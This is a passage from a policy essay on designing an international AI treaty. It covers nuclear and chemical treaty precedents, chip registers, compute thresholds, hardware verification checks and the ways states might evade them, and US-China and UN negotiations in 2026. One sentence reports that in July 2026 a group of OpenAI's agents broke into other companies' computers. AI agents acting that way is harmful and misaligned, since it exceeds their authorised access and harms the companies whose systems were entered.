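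Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. American chemical companies feared losing sales if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied for the convention, and the Senate approved it five days before it took effect.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member country, but none ever has. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Russia blocked action in the Security Council.

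| | Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1970 | Chemical Weapons Convention, from 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did practice change? | Nearly every country without nuclear weapons accepts inspections | Members destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they declared |
| Did the treaty cause it? | Partly, alongside American pressure and promises of protection | Partly, since the two largest owners had already agreed to cut their stocks |
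| Did harm fall? | Fewer countries got the bomb than many expected | Probably, but Syria still used chemical weapons |
| Did activity move elsewhere? | Yes, to undeclared sites | Yes, to undeclared stocks |
| Did others copy it? | Several regions banned nuclear weapons entirely | Nearly every country joined |

### Designs for an AI treaty

Most proposals combine a training limit, a register of chips and an agency with inspectors.

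*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the global halt proposal described earlier, has the strictest limit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of what the largest runs used in 2025, and monitor smaller runs down to 10^22.

Belfield's non-proliferation agreement for chips would control who gets them. A register would give each advanced chip an identity and track it from factory to scrapyard, much as the IAEA tracks plutonium. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made such chips, according to Ansari, so the register could start by recording chips as they leave those factories. Counting chips is also more exact than weighing plutonium, because each chip is a separate item.

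A register needs its own "significant quantity". An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. At that rate, 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, or 8,000 for a year. Inspectors who want to prevent such a run therefore can't lose track of a few thousand chips for long. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia at first couldn't find at Megaspeed could have completed one in about two months, if they were all H100s. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates are in China could do about 20 such three-month runs at once. A treaty with China would have to begin with an amnesty for smuggled chips, since China would otherwise have a reason to leave them off the register.

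An agency could start small, but Belfield acknowledges that building one might take years or decades. A quicker alternative is a body like the Financial Action Task Force, through which governments agree on common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance without a treaty. Lennart Heim and colleagues, whose work Ansari draws on, suggest it as a model for overseeing cloud companies. Such a body would be less effective against a government that itself decided to cheat.

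### The checks a treaty needs most are the least ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware checks, and nobody has yet built most of the ones that best suit a treaty. The table lists ten of the 20.

| Check | What it does | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site visits | Inspectors look at the building and its chips | Usable now | Takes many people and can't watch continuously |
| Power metering | Finds large clusters by their electricity use | Usable now, for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from a climate simulation |
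| Workload classification | Software recognises training from power and network data | Usable now, if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against deliberate disguise |
| Chip register | Follows each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term | Smuggled and older chips |
| Chip location | Times a chip's replies to trusted servers | Near-term | Dedicated equipment might fake the replies |
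| On-chip metering | Counts the operations each chip performs | Needs research | Owners may tamper with it |
| Proof of training | Saved records show how a developer trained a model | Needs research | No version is yet both secure and efficient |
| Guarantee processor | A sealed second chip checks what the first one does | Needs research | May slow the chip down |
| Off-switch | The chip stops unless somebody renews its licence | Needs research | Whoever issues licences gains great power |
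| Joint approval | Several governments must sign before a large run starts | Speculative | Nobody has built a prototype |

Some verification methods would be fairly inexpensive. A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 km. A worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, according to one estimate that Ansari cites. The H100 already has counters for operations, and a tamper-resistant design would take up less than 1% of the chip. Preventing tampering is difficult, though, because the chip's owner has it in a laboratory and may be a government.

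Ansari thinks hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof to be useful. A state could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be expensive and leave traces for inspectors to find. I think this is right for a country that alters its own chips, but it doesn't help with a secret weakness added at the design stage. This matters for China, which would be asked to trust hardware designed mainly by American companies.

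#### Six to eight years

Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that. If work began now, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. But by Ansari's pessimistic estimate, the concentration of chipmaking that makes them enforceable will have eroded by about 2032.

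A treaty that waits for metered chips would regulate AI systems very different from today's, because AI changes a great deal in that time. Five and a half years ago ChatGPT didn't exist, and eight years ago OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers.

The rollout might take less than four years. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, chips sold before the new rule would make up half of it after one year and about 6% after four. But that 6% would equal all the AI computing power in the world when the rule took effect, so inspectors would have to track the old chips too.

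#### What the cruder checks could do now

A treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely on site visits, power records and chip counts. Inspectors can already count the chips in a declared building without a register, and customs data already help trace shipments between countries.

Power use is the best clue to large undeclared sites. A training run of 10^26 operations on 32,000 H100s would draw about 50 megawatts, as much as 40,000 American homes, and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. Training BLOOM, a much smaller model, in 2022 drew on average about as much power as 125 homes, which is too little to reveal a site.

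Developers could try to hide a large run by splitting it among many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but the methods are improving. Milton Mueller, of the Internet Governance Project, argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all computing. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification for its lessons on AI, thinks that with enough preparation, the verification problems would be no worse than those arms inspectors have already handled.

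Mueller's argument is strongest against a limit like 10^24 operations, which 320 H100s could reach in three months. A limit near today's frontier is much easier to check, because a violator needs tens of thousands of chips and a large power supply. I would therefore start with a high limit and crude checks, and lower the limit as the checks improve. Röhrlich points out that the nuclear system also adopted whatever instruments states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones.

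### Where talks stand in December 2026

#### The United States and China

No current talks are about a training limit. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start talks again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

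In September, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term.

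Neither text defines an incident. In mid-November the two governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The GCSP proposal mentioned earlier would address some of these omissions with a shared definition and a deadline of about 72 hours.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The accounts of the meeting differ:

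- China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI "under human control".
- Bessent said that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement.
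- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a deal on "minimum guardrails", which the Chinese account doesn't mention either.

On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United States and China left their dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

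People disagree about whether these talks should aim higher. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practices, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping the export controls. An incident channel can still be a useful start. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the first test ban treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them the year before, and the United States and China have had no comparable crisis over AI.

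#### Wider forums

Few of the many international texts on AI are binding. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's finding that there are hundreds of guides and principles but no comprehensive global framework, and notes that only a few states take part in most of the important efforts.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The NPT took less time than that to go from proposal to entry into force. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted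 binding rules.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but China hasn't signed. To come into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, including three from the Council's own members. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it exempts national security, lets each government choose how to deal with private companies, and has no inspectors.

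In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel, which summarises AI research each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can set rules. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. China publicly supports global governance of AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.
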